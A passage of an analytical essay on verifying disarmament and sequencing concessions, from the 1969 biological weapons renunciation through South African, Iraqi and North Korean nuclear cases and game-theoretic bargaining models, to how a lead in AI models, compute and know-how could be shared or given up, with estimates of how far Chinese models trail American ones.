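On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins. He asked for nothing in return, and no foreign inspectors confirmed the destruction. The United States gave up fairly little, because it had nuclear weapons and its officials saw little use for a weapon that poorer states could copy. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned the weapons for all its members, but it had no inspections either.

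The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

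Most of the evidence on what Moscow believed comes from Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992. He wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the American renunciation was a fraud. He had a reason to say this, because it makes his own work look defensive. But the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff later argued that American double agents had fed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. If Garthoff was right, one part of the American government was giving Moscow reason to doubt the renunciation while another part needed Moscow to believe it.

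Soviet disbelief is probably only part of the explanation. The Soviet programme was decades older than Nixon's decision, and some Soviet biologists were eager to promote genetic engineering to the military. Moscow might have expanded the programme even if it had believed him, since an American renunciation left it without a competitor. Alibek also described visiting former American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991. He saw no sign of a weapons programme, but his superiors still wanted a report saying there was one.

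The American renunciation was also incomplete. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that a CIA official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, against the President's orders. Nixon very likely didn't know. Even a government that sincerely gives up a weapon can't guarantee that every official has complied.

### South Africa

South Africa is the best example of a state that proved it had disarmed, although it dismantled its bombs before any inspector arrived. On 26 February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of six finished devices and an incomplete seventh. By 6 September 1991 technicians had melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state body that had produced it. The country's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect ten days later. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, notes in the Belfer Center's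 *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014) that South Africa's first declaration did not mention the weapons programme. The government finished destroying most of the secret papers on 23 March 1993, and de Klerk told Parliament about the bombs the next day.

The inspectors had no bombs to examine, so they worked forward from the enrichment plant, as the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes. Bombs need the isotope uranium-235, and any that enters a plant must leave in either the enriched product or the leftovers. The inspectors checked many thousands of operating records to see whether the amounts balanced, and separately estimated how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have made. They also compared records of the uranium sent to the bomb makers with records of what was returned, and checked the identification numbers of surviving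 parts against the logbooks.

In September 1993 the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. It had found no indication that any usable weapon components survived. Its caution was warranted because, according to Göttsche, poor measurements of the waste made the amount of uranium-235 in the enriched product uncertain by 526 kilograms. That is enough for 21 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms each. South Africa put the actual discrepancy at less than a fifth of that, which could still have been enough for four bombs. Inspectors declared the uranium fully accounted for only after remeasuring the waste, which took several years. In its statement for 2010, the IAEA concluded for the first time that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use.

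The programme was small, and its production records survived, although the government had burned most of the weapons papers. The government also gave the inspectors access to every site they asked to visit. It had a respectable reason for burning the papers, because bomb designs are useful to anyone who wants a bomb. The inspectors themselves advised it to destroy the remaining archive after three months. A responsible government may therefore have to destroy some of the records that would help prove what it built.

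### Iraq

Before the Gulf War, the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq worked towards a bomb at undeclared ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, says this failure pushed governments to strengthen inspections greatly. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and to give them up under supervision. Iraq declared some of what it had. That summer it secretly destroyed much of the rest, partly to hide how much there had been, and kept few usable records.

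Accounting worked well at first. The IAEA had made 26 inspection missions in Iraq by late 1994, according to a United Nations record (1994). A separate UN commission covered the other weapons, and it found that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. After that, inspectors had good reason to doubt whatever Iraq told them, even when it was true.

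In January 2003 the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that an Iraqi air force document indicated Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. Blix treated those bombs as unaccounted for, though he warned the following month against assuming that they existed. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that it had found no stockpiles and that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

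Iraq's missing records were weaker evidence of hidden weapons than they seemed. Suppose observers think there is an even chance that a government is hiding weapons, and that a government hiding them would fail to produce good records 95 per cent of the time, while one that had destroyed them hastily would fail 80 per cent of the time. When no good records appear, the chance that the government is hiding weapons rises only from 50 to 54 per cent. Still, Iraq could do very little to lower that chance. Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraqi obstruction explains part of the suspicion, but full cooperation in 2003 would not have recreated the missing records.

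Gromyko's draft, which put the ban first, risked the same problem, because any inspectors would have arrived after the bombs were gone and would have had only American paperwork to examine.

### North Korea

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained only a few dozen grams. The IAEA sampled the plutonium and the waste left by the process. If both came from the same fuel, their plutonium should have contained the same share of plutonium-240, an isotope that builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor. According to Göttsche, the share was 2.4 per cent in the declared plutonium but about 2.25 per cent in the plutonium in the waste. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated kilograms more than it had declared. In each later agreement, negotiators had to decide when North Korea would account for the difference.

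| Agreement | Early steps | Steps left for later | When it stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed Framework, 1994 | North Korea freezes its plutonium plants. The United States arranges fuel oil and two power reactors. | A full account of past plutonium, then dismantling | Late 2002 |
| Six-party agreements, 2005 to 2007 | North Korea disables its main plants and declares its programme. It receives fuel aid, and the United States takes it off its list of terrorism sponsors. | Verification, then giving up the weapons | December 2008 |
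| Hanoi proposal, 2019 | North Korea dismantles the Yongbyon complex. The main UN sanctions of 2016 and 2017 end. | Other sites and the weapons | At the summit |

The Agreed Framework required North Korea to satisfy the IAEA about its nuclear past after a significant part of the reactor project was complete, but before the key nuclear components arrived. This timing was clever because North Korea would by then have seen real construction, while its partners would still hold the parts it needed. But construction fell years behind, so the question was still open in October 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The fuel oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. Its spent fuel had never left the country, so it soon had plutonium for several bombs. The freeze had some value, since it gave the United States eight years without new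 plutonium production at Yongbyon, but it was easy to undo.

In September 2005 the six governments adopted the rule "commitment for commitment, action for action". The rule works best when both actions are about equally hard to reverse. A country can restart a disabled reactor, and Washington can put a government back on a list, but neither side can undo a thorough inspection. North Korea blew up a cooling tower and handed over thousands of pages of operating records. The talks then broke down over verification, including whether inspectors could take samples, the method that had caught North Korea in 1992.

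At Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle Yongbyon, the nuclear complex that outsiders knew best. Donald Trump wanted more, including sites North Korea had not declared. If the United States had accepted Kim's offer, it would have given up much of its leverage without knowing what remained. Trump's demand would have required North Korea to give a list of its remaining sites, and thus of potential targets, to a government that had recently threatened to attack it. Shortly before the summit, the Heritage Foundation (2019) complained that Americans had no common standard for telling a good deal from a bad one. Without such a standard, North Korea couldn't know what it would have to do at the last stage.

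North Korea may never have meant to give up its weapons, in which case no sequence of steps would have worked. It was also the weaker party, and the weapons were its best protection if the other side went back on its word, so it had more reason than most to give them up last.

### Confirming a warhead without seeing inside it

Even a state willing to give up warheads won't show foreigners the inside of one, so inspectors need another way to tell a real warhead from a decoy. They can measure the radiation from a closed container, but a detailed measurement would reveal the design. The usual solution is an *information barrier*, a device that takes the full measurement, keeps it hidden and displays only a pass or a fail.

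The simplest test checks attributes, such as whether the container holds more than a set amount of weapons-grade plutonium. A state could cheat by putting a lump of plutonium in a box. *Template comparison* is stricter. Inspectors choose a warhead at random from a deployed missile, where a state is unlikely to keep decoys, and store its radiation pattern behind the barrier. They then compare other warheads of that type with the stored pattern. According to *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), much work remains before template methods are safe against both hoaxes and leaks.

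After inspectors confirm that an object is a warhead, they have to keep track of it. Fetter (1997) proposed tagging warheads and monitoring everything that passes through the gates of the dismantling plant. Inspectors could then wait outside while workers took a tagged warhead apart, and they could check the containers of fissile material that came out.

The host fears that the measuring device will reveal secrets, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it. Britain and Norway began working on this problem together in 2007. In an exercise in Norway in June 2009, Norwegians played the nuclear power and the British played the inspectors, the reverse of their real positions. Their mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The exercise could test whether inspectors could follow an object through dismantling without learning secrets, but not whether they could recognise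 a real warhead.

Podvig and colleagues describe *deferred verification*, which avoids examining warheads. A state declares how much fissile material is in its weapons and active military stock, and closes that part of its nuclear complex to inspectors. Inspectors measure the material only as it leaves, when it no longer reveals a design. If the total matches once the closed part is empty, the declaration was correct. The method suits a state that fears inspection, but its rivals must wait until the last stage for the definitive check. It also can't detect warheads that the state never declared, and Göttsche writes that no reliable method exists for finding those.

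### What is left after destruction

According to the IAEA, the inspectors in South Africa counted a part as destroyed if, among other criteria, restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than making a new one. They applied a similar standard to two shafts in the Kalahari desert that South Africa had dug for nuclear tests and later plugged with sand and concrete. The standard is sensible, but a state can meet it while still employing everyone who built the original parts.

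Fissile material is often the slowest part of a bomb to replace, so the speed of rebuilding depends heavily on the form the material is in. The IAEA estimates that a state with its factories and other components ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. Starting from plutonium in spent fuel would take one to three months, and from low-enriched uranium, three to twelve. Diluting or burying material can therefore delay rebuilding but not prevent it.

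Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons does fade. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing them depends on judgement that people learn by doing and can't fully write down, so a country that stopped would slowly lose it. In the 2000s the United States struggled for years to remake a material for one of its own warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experienced staff had left. But it eventually succeeded, and forgetting on this scale takes decades.

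Suppose a disarmed leader could rebuild in *L* years and the follower would need *F* years to build its first weapon. The leader's head start is then *F* − *L*. If *L* is one year and *F* is four, the leader still has a three-year lead after scrapping its last bomb. It can shrink that lead by destroying its plants, which raises *L*, but its experience will probably keep *L* below *F* for a long time. Teaching the follower would close the gap faster, by lowering *F*.

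Acheson's committee planned something like this for the last stage of its 1946 schedule. That step would have ended the American advantage by letting others share it, but it would also have left more people able to build a bomb. Because the step can't be undone, a leader has good reason to leave it until last, and a follower can reasonably doubt that it will ever happen.

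## 1960 to 2022: what bargaining models say about acceptable sequences

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling advised that when neither side will trust the other with a large concession, they can exchange many small ones. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to charity if the other does. Whoever pays first may be the only one to pay, so neither starts. If they take turns making small donations, each can test the other while risking little money, and stop at the first missed payment. Schelling also recommended settling a few minor issues first, for practice. As Myerson (2009) observes, Schelling taught more through examples than through general mathematics, so others had to work out when his advice succeeds.

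### Cutting a concession into steps

The numbers here are only illustrative. A concession is worth *C* = 100 to the side that makes it, and the two sides divide it into *n* equal steps. A side that cheats keeps one step it owed, worth *C*/*n*, and then the other side stops cooperating. The cheat thereby forfeits a continuing benefit worth *b* = 15, which might be trade or relief from an arms race. Both sides will keep going if

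*C*/*n* ≤ *b*

If some part of the capability can't be cut into pieces smaller than *m*, then *m* must also be no larger than *b*.

| How the sides divide the concession | Largest step | Does the exchange hold? |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 100 | No |
| Five steps | 20 | No |
| Seven steps | 14.3 | Yes, but only just |
| Ten steps | 10 | Yes |
| Any number of steps, with one piece of 20 that can't be cut | At least 20 | No |

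Dividing the exchange into small steps reduces how much continuing benefit the sides need, but they still need some. If a side that cheats loses only the remaining steps of the exchange, it has nothing to lose by cheating at the last one. The other side can foresee this and will not take its own last step, which removes the reason to take the step before it, and so on back to the first.

In 1946 the American arsenal was hard to give up in small steps, even though it consisted of separate bombs. There were nine by the end of the year. If the arsenal was worth 100 and each bomb an equal share, scrapping them one at a time would have meant steps of about 11, which a benefit of 15 could support. But the United States would still have had a monopoly after scrapping eight, so the ninth could have been worth much more than the others. If it alone was worth 50, no schedule would have worked without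 a benefit of at least 50. Washington also had a few large plants that could replace the bombs, and shutting even one would have been a big step.

A continuing benefit of that size is hard to find in 1946. Electricity from atomic energy was years away. The Soviet Union wanted American credits for reconstruction, but Congress could have cut them off for reasons unrelated to the bomb. The most valuable benefit was avoiding an arms race, but it mattered less to Stalin if he wanted a bomb anyway.

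### Promises between states whose power is changing

Schelling described a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim would gladly promise to keep quiet, but once free he has no reason to keep the promise. Both would be better off if he could bind himself, and he can't. (Schelling's suggestion was that the victim confess to something that would expose him to blackmail.)

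The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell studied the same problem between states whose relative power is changing. A follower may promise generous treatment in return for a decisive capability, but once the leader gives it up, the follower can demand new terms and the leader will be less able to resist.

In symbols, suppose the two states again divide a benefit worth 1 each year, with next year counting δ = 0.9 as much as this one. Let *W*₀ be what a state could expect in total if it broke off now, and *W*₁ what it could expect if it broke off next year, after its concession. This year the other side can offer it at most 1, the whole benefit. Next year the other side needs to offer only enough to stop it from breaking off, which is *W*₁. A state will therefore make the concession only if

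*W*₀ ≤ 1 + δ*W*₁

Suppose the leader could expect 6.5 from a breakdown if it still has its bombs and 4 if it has given them up. The right side is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the leader refuses to give them up first. Suppose also that the follower could expect 3 from a breakdown while its mines and factories are secret and 1 after inspectors have seen them. The right side is then 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the follower refuses to open up first. Each refuses even if the other is sincere today, because neither can control what the other will want next year.

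Smaller steps help here too. With these numbers, the leader can let its position fall from 6.5 to 6.1 in the first year. It needs six yearly steps to get down to 4, and the follower needs three to get down to 1. But the side that is weakening must receive nearly all the benefit in the meantime, and the two sides can't both receive it at once. It is easier to pair concessions so that neither side's prospects in a breakdown change much, which was the aim of the matched schedules of the 1950s.

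Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have weakened first, so the inequality implies that it needed something valuable from the Americans at that point. The plan offered only some theory and a place in the authority.

Fearon found another difficulty in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, which models states that first bargain over terms and then decide each year whether to keep to them. If they care a great deal about the future, they are less likely to cheat, because cheating would lose them a long stream of benefits. But they also have to live with the terms for longer, so they have more reason to hold out for better ones. The atomic treaty was supposed to be permanent, so some of the deadlock over it may have been hard bargaining by governments that expected the first text to bind them for decades.

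### Steps that nobody can take back

In many bargains, a side that suspects cheating can take back what it has given, but not if the steps are irreversible. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) models two players who each choose a level of cooperation that they can later raise but never lower. It gives disarmament as an example, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild. Each player prefers to cooperate less itself and have the other cooperate more. Neither can cheat by undoing an earlier step, but neither can punish the other that way either, so the only punishment is to refuse to go further.

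The players therefore can't start with full cooperation, because they would have nothing left to withhold. They have to move gradually, and every step has to leave a later one worth waiting for. So no equilibrium has a last step, because a player who knew that a round was the last would hold back and let the other side move.

In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, a player at level *c* facing an opponent at level *d* receives *d* − *c*²/2 each period, and each period counts 0.8 times as much as the one before. Joint benefits are highest when both players are at level 1. On the best path they can sustain, the first level is 0.4, and each later level is 0.4 + *c*²/1.6, where *c* is the previous level.

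| Round | Level of cooperation | Increase in that round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Limit, never reached | 0.80 | |
| Full cooperation | 1.00 | |

The early steps are large because so much later cooperation depends on them. The steps then shrink, and cooperation approaches 0.8 instead of 1. Close to full cooperation, further progress is worth little, but a player can still save a good deal by holding back. At level 0.95, for example, a joint step of 0.01 would be worth about 0.0005 to each player, and a player that skipped its own part would save nearly 0.01. More patient players get further, but players that discount the future at all stop short of 1.

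The shortfall depends on benefits shrinking smoothly near the end. In a version where every step is worth the same, patient players can get as close to full cooperation as they like, and impatient ones don't cooperate at all. Neither version quite fits nuclear disarmament, where the final bombs may matter more than the earlier ones. But the last step is a problem in both versions. In disarmament it can't be made arbitrarily small, because a country either has a usable bomb or doesn't, so something outside the exchange has to make that step worthwhile.

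Lockwood and Thomas also compare players who move at the same time with players who take turns. Taking turns can't improve on the best simultaneous outcome, but it can come arbitrarily close if the players are patient enough. This suggests that two patient states could largely stop arguing about who goes first if they could make the steps small. But the model's players are identical, and in the 1946 dispute only one of the two countries had atomic bombs.

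The two sides also differed in what they could take back, since the United States could rebuild its bombs but the Soviet Union couldn't make a surveyed uranium deposit secret again. If the Americans had stalled, the Soviet Union's main recourse would have been to withhold later steps. If the leader destroys its plants as well as its bombs, the follower has less to fear from a change of mind, but the leader loses its means of punishing a follower that cheats.

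### A pact to share other discoveries

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the leader keeps its lead in the decisive capability but shares other discoveries, and the follower gives up one dangerous line of research in return. The leader keeps sharing because the follower could resume racing at any time. They wrote the model with AI in mind, but it could describe other races to a milestone. The results come from a preliminary draft.

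Two states each have a stock of basic knowledge, and the leader is *G* units ahead. In every period, the following happens:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν. It also has a probability φ of causing an accident, which costs both states λ.
3. Each discovery that goes beyond what anyone knew before has a probability θ of being the decisive breakthrough. If it is, the race ends. The winner receives τ in every later period, and the loser pays κ.
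4. Otherwise, the leader decides how much of its knowledge to give the follower. The follower runs no risk of accident with this knowledge, because the leader has already tried it out.

Each unit of knowledge yields α per period. The leader receives all of α from each unit that only it has, and the two states split α equally for each unit they both have.

Under the pact, the leader does all the research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, which keeps the gap at *G*. If the leader fails to share, or if the follower does any research, both abandon the pact and behave as they would have without it. Both benefit from the pact because the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, the follower receives a growing stock of knowledge without doing any research, and there are fewer accidents.

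The leader has an incentive to stop sharing. In the paper's main numerical example, α is 0.9 and each period counts 0.95 as much as the one before. The leader would gain 0.45 per period, or about 9 in total, by keeping a single discovery to itself, and it would keep later discoveries too. But winning the race rather than losing it is worth 5 per period, or about 100 in total. The leader will share unless it is sure of winning.

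### Why the gap must be neither too large nor too small

In the same example, ν is 0.4 and θ is 0.1. If the pact collapses and both states race, a follower that is *g* units behind wins with a probability of about 0.5 × 0.693^*g*. The table lists this probability beside the choices that Stafford and Trager report.

| Gap | Follower's chance of winning a race | Would the follower keep the pact? | Would the leader keep the pact? |
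|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | Yes | No |
| 5 | 8% | Yes | No |

In this example the pact works at only one size of gap between the leader and the follower, although other values allow a wider range. A follower that is close behind would rather try to win, and if it is far behind, it would welcome the help but the leader doesn't need to offer it anything to stop competing.

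The gap does not always have to be in the middle. If basic discoveries are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without any pact. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader may keep sharing with a hopeless follower to stop it from experimenting. If basic discoveries are worth too much, both states race whatever the gap.

Raising the stakes can make a pact easier to sustain, because the leader will keep it only if it is frightened enough of losing the race. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing, κ, from 4 to 1, the follower would accept the pact but the leader would not keep it, whatever the gap between them.

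### Why the pact can survive imperfect monitoring

Stafford and Trager test the pact by limiting what each side can see, one side at a time. In the first test, the leader can't see whether the follower is doing research. A follower that cheats still has to pay for its research, can't openly use what it finds, and would be exposed by an accident. It could have had the leader's older discoveries for free. If the breakthrough is far off, or accidents are likely or damaging, the follower does better to comply, even though the leader can't see what it does. For some parameter values, it would comply even if secret research could never cause an accident that exposed it, because it would still save the cost of the research. For other values, the follower would cheat, so the leader never agrees to the pact.

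In the second test, the follower can't see whether the leader has discovered anything. The follower couldn't verify a promise to share one old discovery for each new one, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule instead. This can work if the chance and value of each discovery are moderate and the breakthrough is unlikely to come soon. But an unlucky leader may have nothing left to share when a transfer is due. The pact then collapses even though nobody cheated, because the follower can't tell whether the leader has run out of discoveries or is withholding them.

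These are encouraging results, but each test blinds only one side.

### Why money works less well

The leader could instead pay the follower to stay out of the race. A single large payment fails because the follower can take the money and resume its research. Regular payments can fail because the leader's knowledge grows while the follower's doesn't. Eventually the gap is so wide that the follower is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The follower foresees this and plans to start racing just before that point. The leader foresees that in turn, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the gap constant, so the follower remains a threat.

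Regular payments can still work when discoveries come slowly, because the follower can expect many years of income before the leader stops. In some cases only payments work. The advantage of sharing is greatest when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a test

Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and all parties agreed to facilitate the exchange of civilian nuclear technology. The original American and Soviet draft dealt only with preventing the spread of weapons. Other governments objected to a permanent division between countries with and without bombs, and from the second half of 1967 the superpowers added guarantees of civilian exchange.

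The gap between the superpowers and these countries seems to fit the model. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of them could build a bomb within a decade, so they were close enough to worry the superpowers, but most were far enough away to accept civilian help. The historian Dane Swango doubts that the treaty was such a bargain. He points out that the United States did not commit itself to helping countries that signed, and that it was willing to share technology with some that did not. Some studies also find that civilian assistance makes a country more likely to seek a bomb, which is a problem for a pact that relies on the follower's ability to race.

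The treaty was also easier to arrange than Baruch's plan because the leaders kept their bombs. They promised to give them up but set no date.

### The pact applied to 1946

In 1946 the United States knew more than anyone about reactors and the production of fissile material, so it had knowledge to share, and the Soviet Union had a bomb program to give up. But the United States had already built the bomb, so the Soviet Union could threaten only to end the American monopoly, not to get there first. A pact that exchanged civilian knowledge for Soviet restraint would have protected that monopoly and required the Soviet Union to accept American bombs indefinitely. Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan even though it offered the Soviet Union more than such a pact would have.

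It is also doubtful that the gap was in the range where a pact could work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a later model of AI competition, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. The second figure matters more to a leader deciding whether to share, and for a first bomb it turned out to be about three years. Groves expected closer to twenty. If he was right, the follower was too far behind for the leader to bother with a pact. Stalin had mines and spies, so he had reason to think he was close enough to keep going. For a pact to hold, each government has to think the gap is in the range where it would cooperate, and in 1946 each government's estimate gave it a reason not to.

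The civilian knowledge would also have helped the Soviet Union build a bomb. This is useful in the model because it maintains the follower's threat, which makes the leader keep its promises. But it would have given Washington a reason to reject the pact, and after August 1946 sharing the knowledge would have been illegal without the approval of Congress or the Senate.

### What the models leave out

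These models treat each state as a single person with fixed aims. *Re-election and Renegotiation* adds an election during the talks, and any deal made before the vote becomes the starting point for renegotiation after it. The prospect of a new government can help an agreement or wreck it, depending on what the parties and voters want. A modest first agreement in 1946 might have limited what the next Congress could demand. The sharing pact has no elections, although over a long race several successive governments would have to keep handing valuable knowledge to a rival.

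Mistaken beliefs also get little attention. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that both countries have the same information and see the same benefits and risks. That makes coordination easier to analyse, but it does not fit Groves and Stalin, whose estimates differed. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) notes that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into speed and too little into safety, while one that learns it is far behind may drop out. Better information could therefore either slow a race or persuade a follower that it still has a chance.

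The model of the sharing pact also leaves out war, sabotage and third countries, and assumes that both sides agree on what counts as one unit of knowledge. Real negotiators would have to define that unit so that the follower had something definite to demand. Stafford and Trager suggest requiring the leader to release all its research up to a certain date, or particular milestones on a schedule.

Rivals may not adopt a pact even when it is workable in a model. The same parameter values always allow an equilibrium without cooperation, and in the cases where a pact is most needed, that equilibrium is a race. If each side expects the other to race, racing is its best response, even when both would prefer the pact and would keep it once it had begun.

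## 2023 to 2026: what an AI leader has to give up, and for how long

Stafford and Trager's pact requires a gap of the right size and something definite for the leader to hand over. In 1946 governments knew what a bomb was but could only guess at the gap. Several organisations now publish estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones, but "AI lead" is a loose term for several things. What happens when a government tries to share its lead or give it up depends heavily on which of them is meant.

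### The parts of an AI lead

Besides weights and compute, the parts are research know-how, the people who have it, and *deployment*, which means selling access to models or using them inside the company that built them.

| Part | Can the leader hand it over in portions? | Can the leader take it back? | Can the leader show that it is gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, one model at a time | No, once someone else has a copy | No |
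| Know-how | Yes, one result at a time | No | No |
| Compute | Yes, chip by chip or site by site | Yes, if it can still reach the chips or disable them | Yes for declared chips, no for hidden ones |
| Skilled people | Yes, by moving them to other work or other countries | Yes, but not what they have taught | It can show where they work, not what they remember |
| Deployment | Yes, by country, customer or task | Yes, by closing accounts | Yes for public services, hardly at all for use inside a company |

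A leader can't usefully hand over a tenth of a model's weights, the numbers the model runs on, because the model won't run on a tenth of them. It can hand over an older or weaker model, or keep the weights on its own servers and let the follower use the model over the internet. A follower may not value such access much, because the leader can easily ration it or cut it off, just as Gorbachev had little use for the "benefits" of a shield that Americans might operate. But the leader can't withdraw everything the access provided, because a follower can record the model's answers and train its own model on them, a practice called *distillation*.

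A leader can publish its research gradually, but it may not control when rivals learn it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that even a project as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas about as fast as the wartime bomb projects did, so rival teams would stay close behind.

Skilled people know a lot that nobody has written down. Bomb designers may lose their skill over decades without practice, but an AI researcher can practise on any machine with a few good chips. If a government moved its AI researchers to other work, their research would slow down, but they wouldn't forget much.

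Compute is the part most like uranium, because a country that ships its chips abroad no longer has them.

### Weights and fissile material

A leader that shares an AI model's weights loses its exclusive use of the model but still has the model, because the weights are a computer file and the sender keeps the original. To give the model up, the leader would have to delete every copy. This differs from nuclear material, since a state that hands a kilogram of plutonium to an international authority has a kilogram less.

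A leader also cannot take back a copy it has shared. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone could download the weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did so and ran the model on its own servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai cannot get that copy back. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that after an open release, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban a user, update the safeguards or withdraw the model.

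Each kilogram of plutonium takes about as much work to produce as the one before, whereas almost all the work of producing an AI model's weights goes into the first copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Accounts of a small plutonium stock can be wrong by 1 per cent and still rule out a hidden bomb, but accounts of weights can't miss even one copy, because each copy is the whole model.

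A hidden copy of an AI model is less dangerous than a hidden bomb in some ways. Its owner needs a great many chips to use it on a large scale, and it becomes obsolete as others build better models. But the copy would not become obsolete if a treaty stopped everyone from building better models.

### How far behind the follower is

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch measures how long ago the best American score was last at or below that day's best Chinese score, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. By this method, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap was widest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed OpenAI's GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. When the data end, in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that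 April, so the gap was about eight months and would keep growing until the next strong Chinese release.

Other estimates compare particular models or skills. CAISI estimates each model's ability from the test questions it gets right. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, use Epoch's index to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. AISI tests only cyber skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give a later figure for those skills in *The Epoch Brief*.

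| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 | 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 overall, or Opus 4.6 in cyber | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
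| AISI, summer 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and earlier closed ones, in cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, in cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates differ partly because the sources count from different dates. Epoch starts when American models surpassed a given score, while CAISI and AISI start when the matching American model came out. If that model stayed at the top for three months, CAISI and AISI will report a gap three months longer than Epoch's for the same pair of models. A difference of a month or two between these sources therefore means little.

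The choice of tests has a greater effect on the measured gap. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance, kept some of them private, and estimated that the model was eight months behind. Public tests on which all the models score near the maximum make almost any gap look small. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent and the leading American model 100, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78.

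CAISI is also part of one of the two governments. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency probably has a political agenda, and contrasts the widening gap CAISI reports with the fairly steady one in an index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

For cyber skills, AISI gave its models 70 short tasks, five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and just under seven on the networks. AISI had found gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the follower seemed to be catching up. But AISI warned that this did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps two American models made in April 2026.

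The next big Chinese release, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, suggested that the warning was sensible. The two institutes jointly tested it in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, and that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

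These figures compare models that testers could access. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how to release two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lead is longer than the measured one.

### What seven months amounts to

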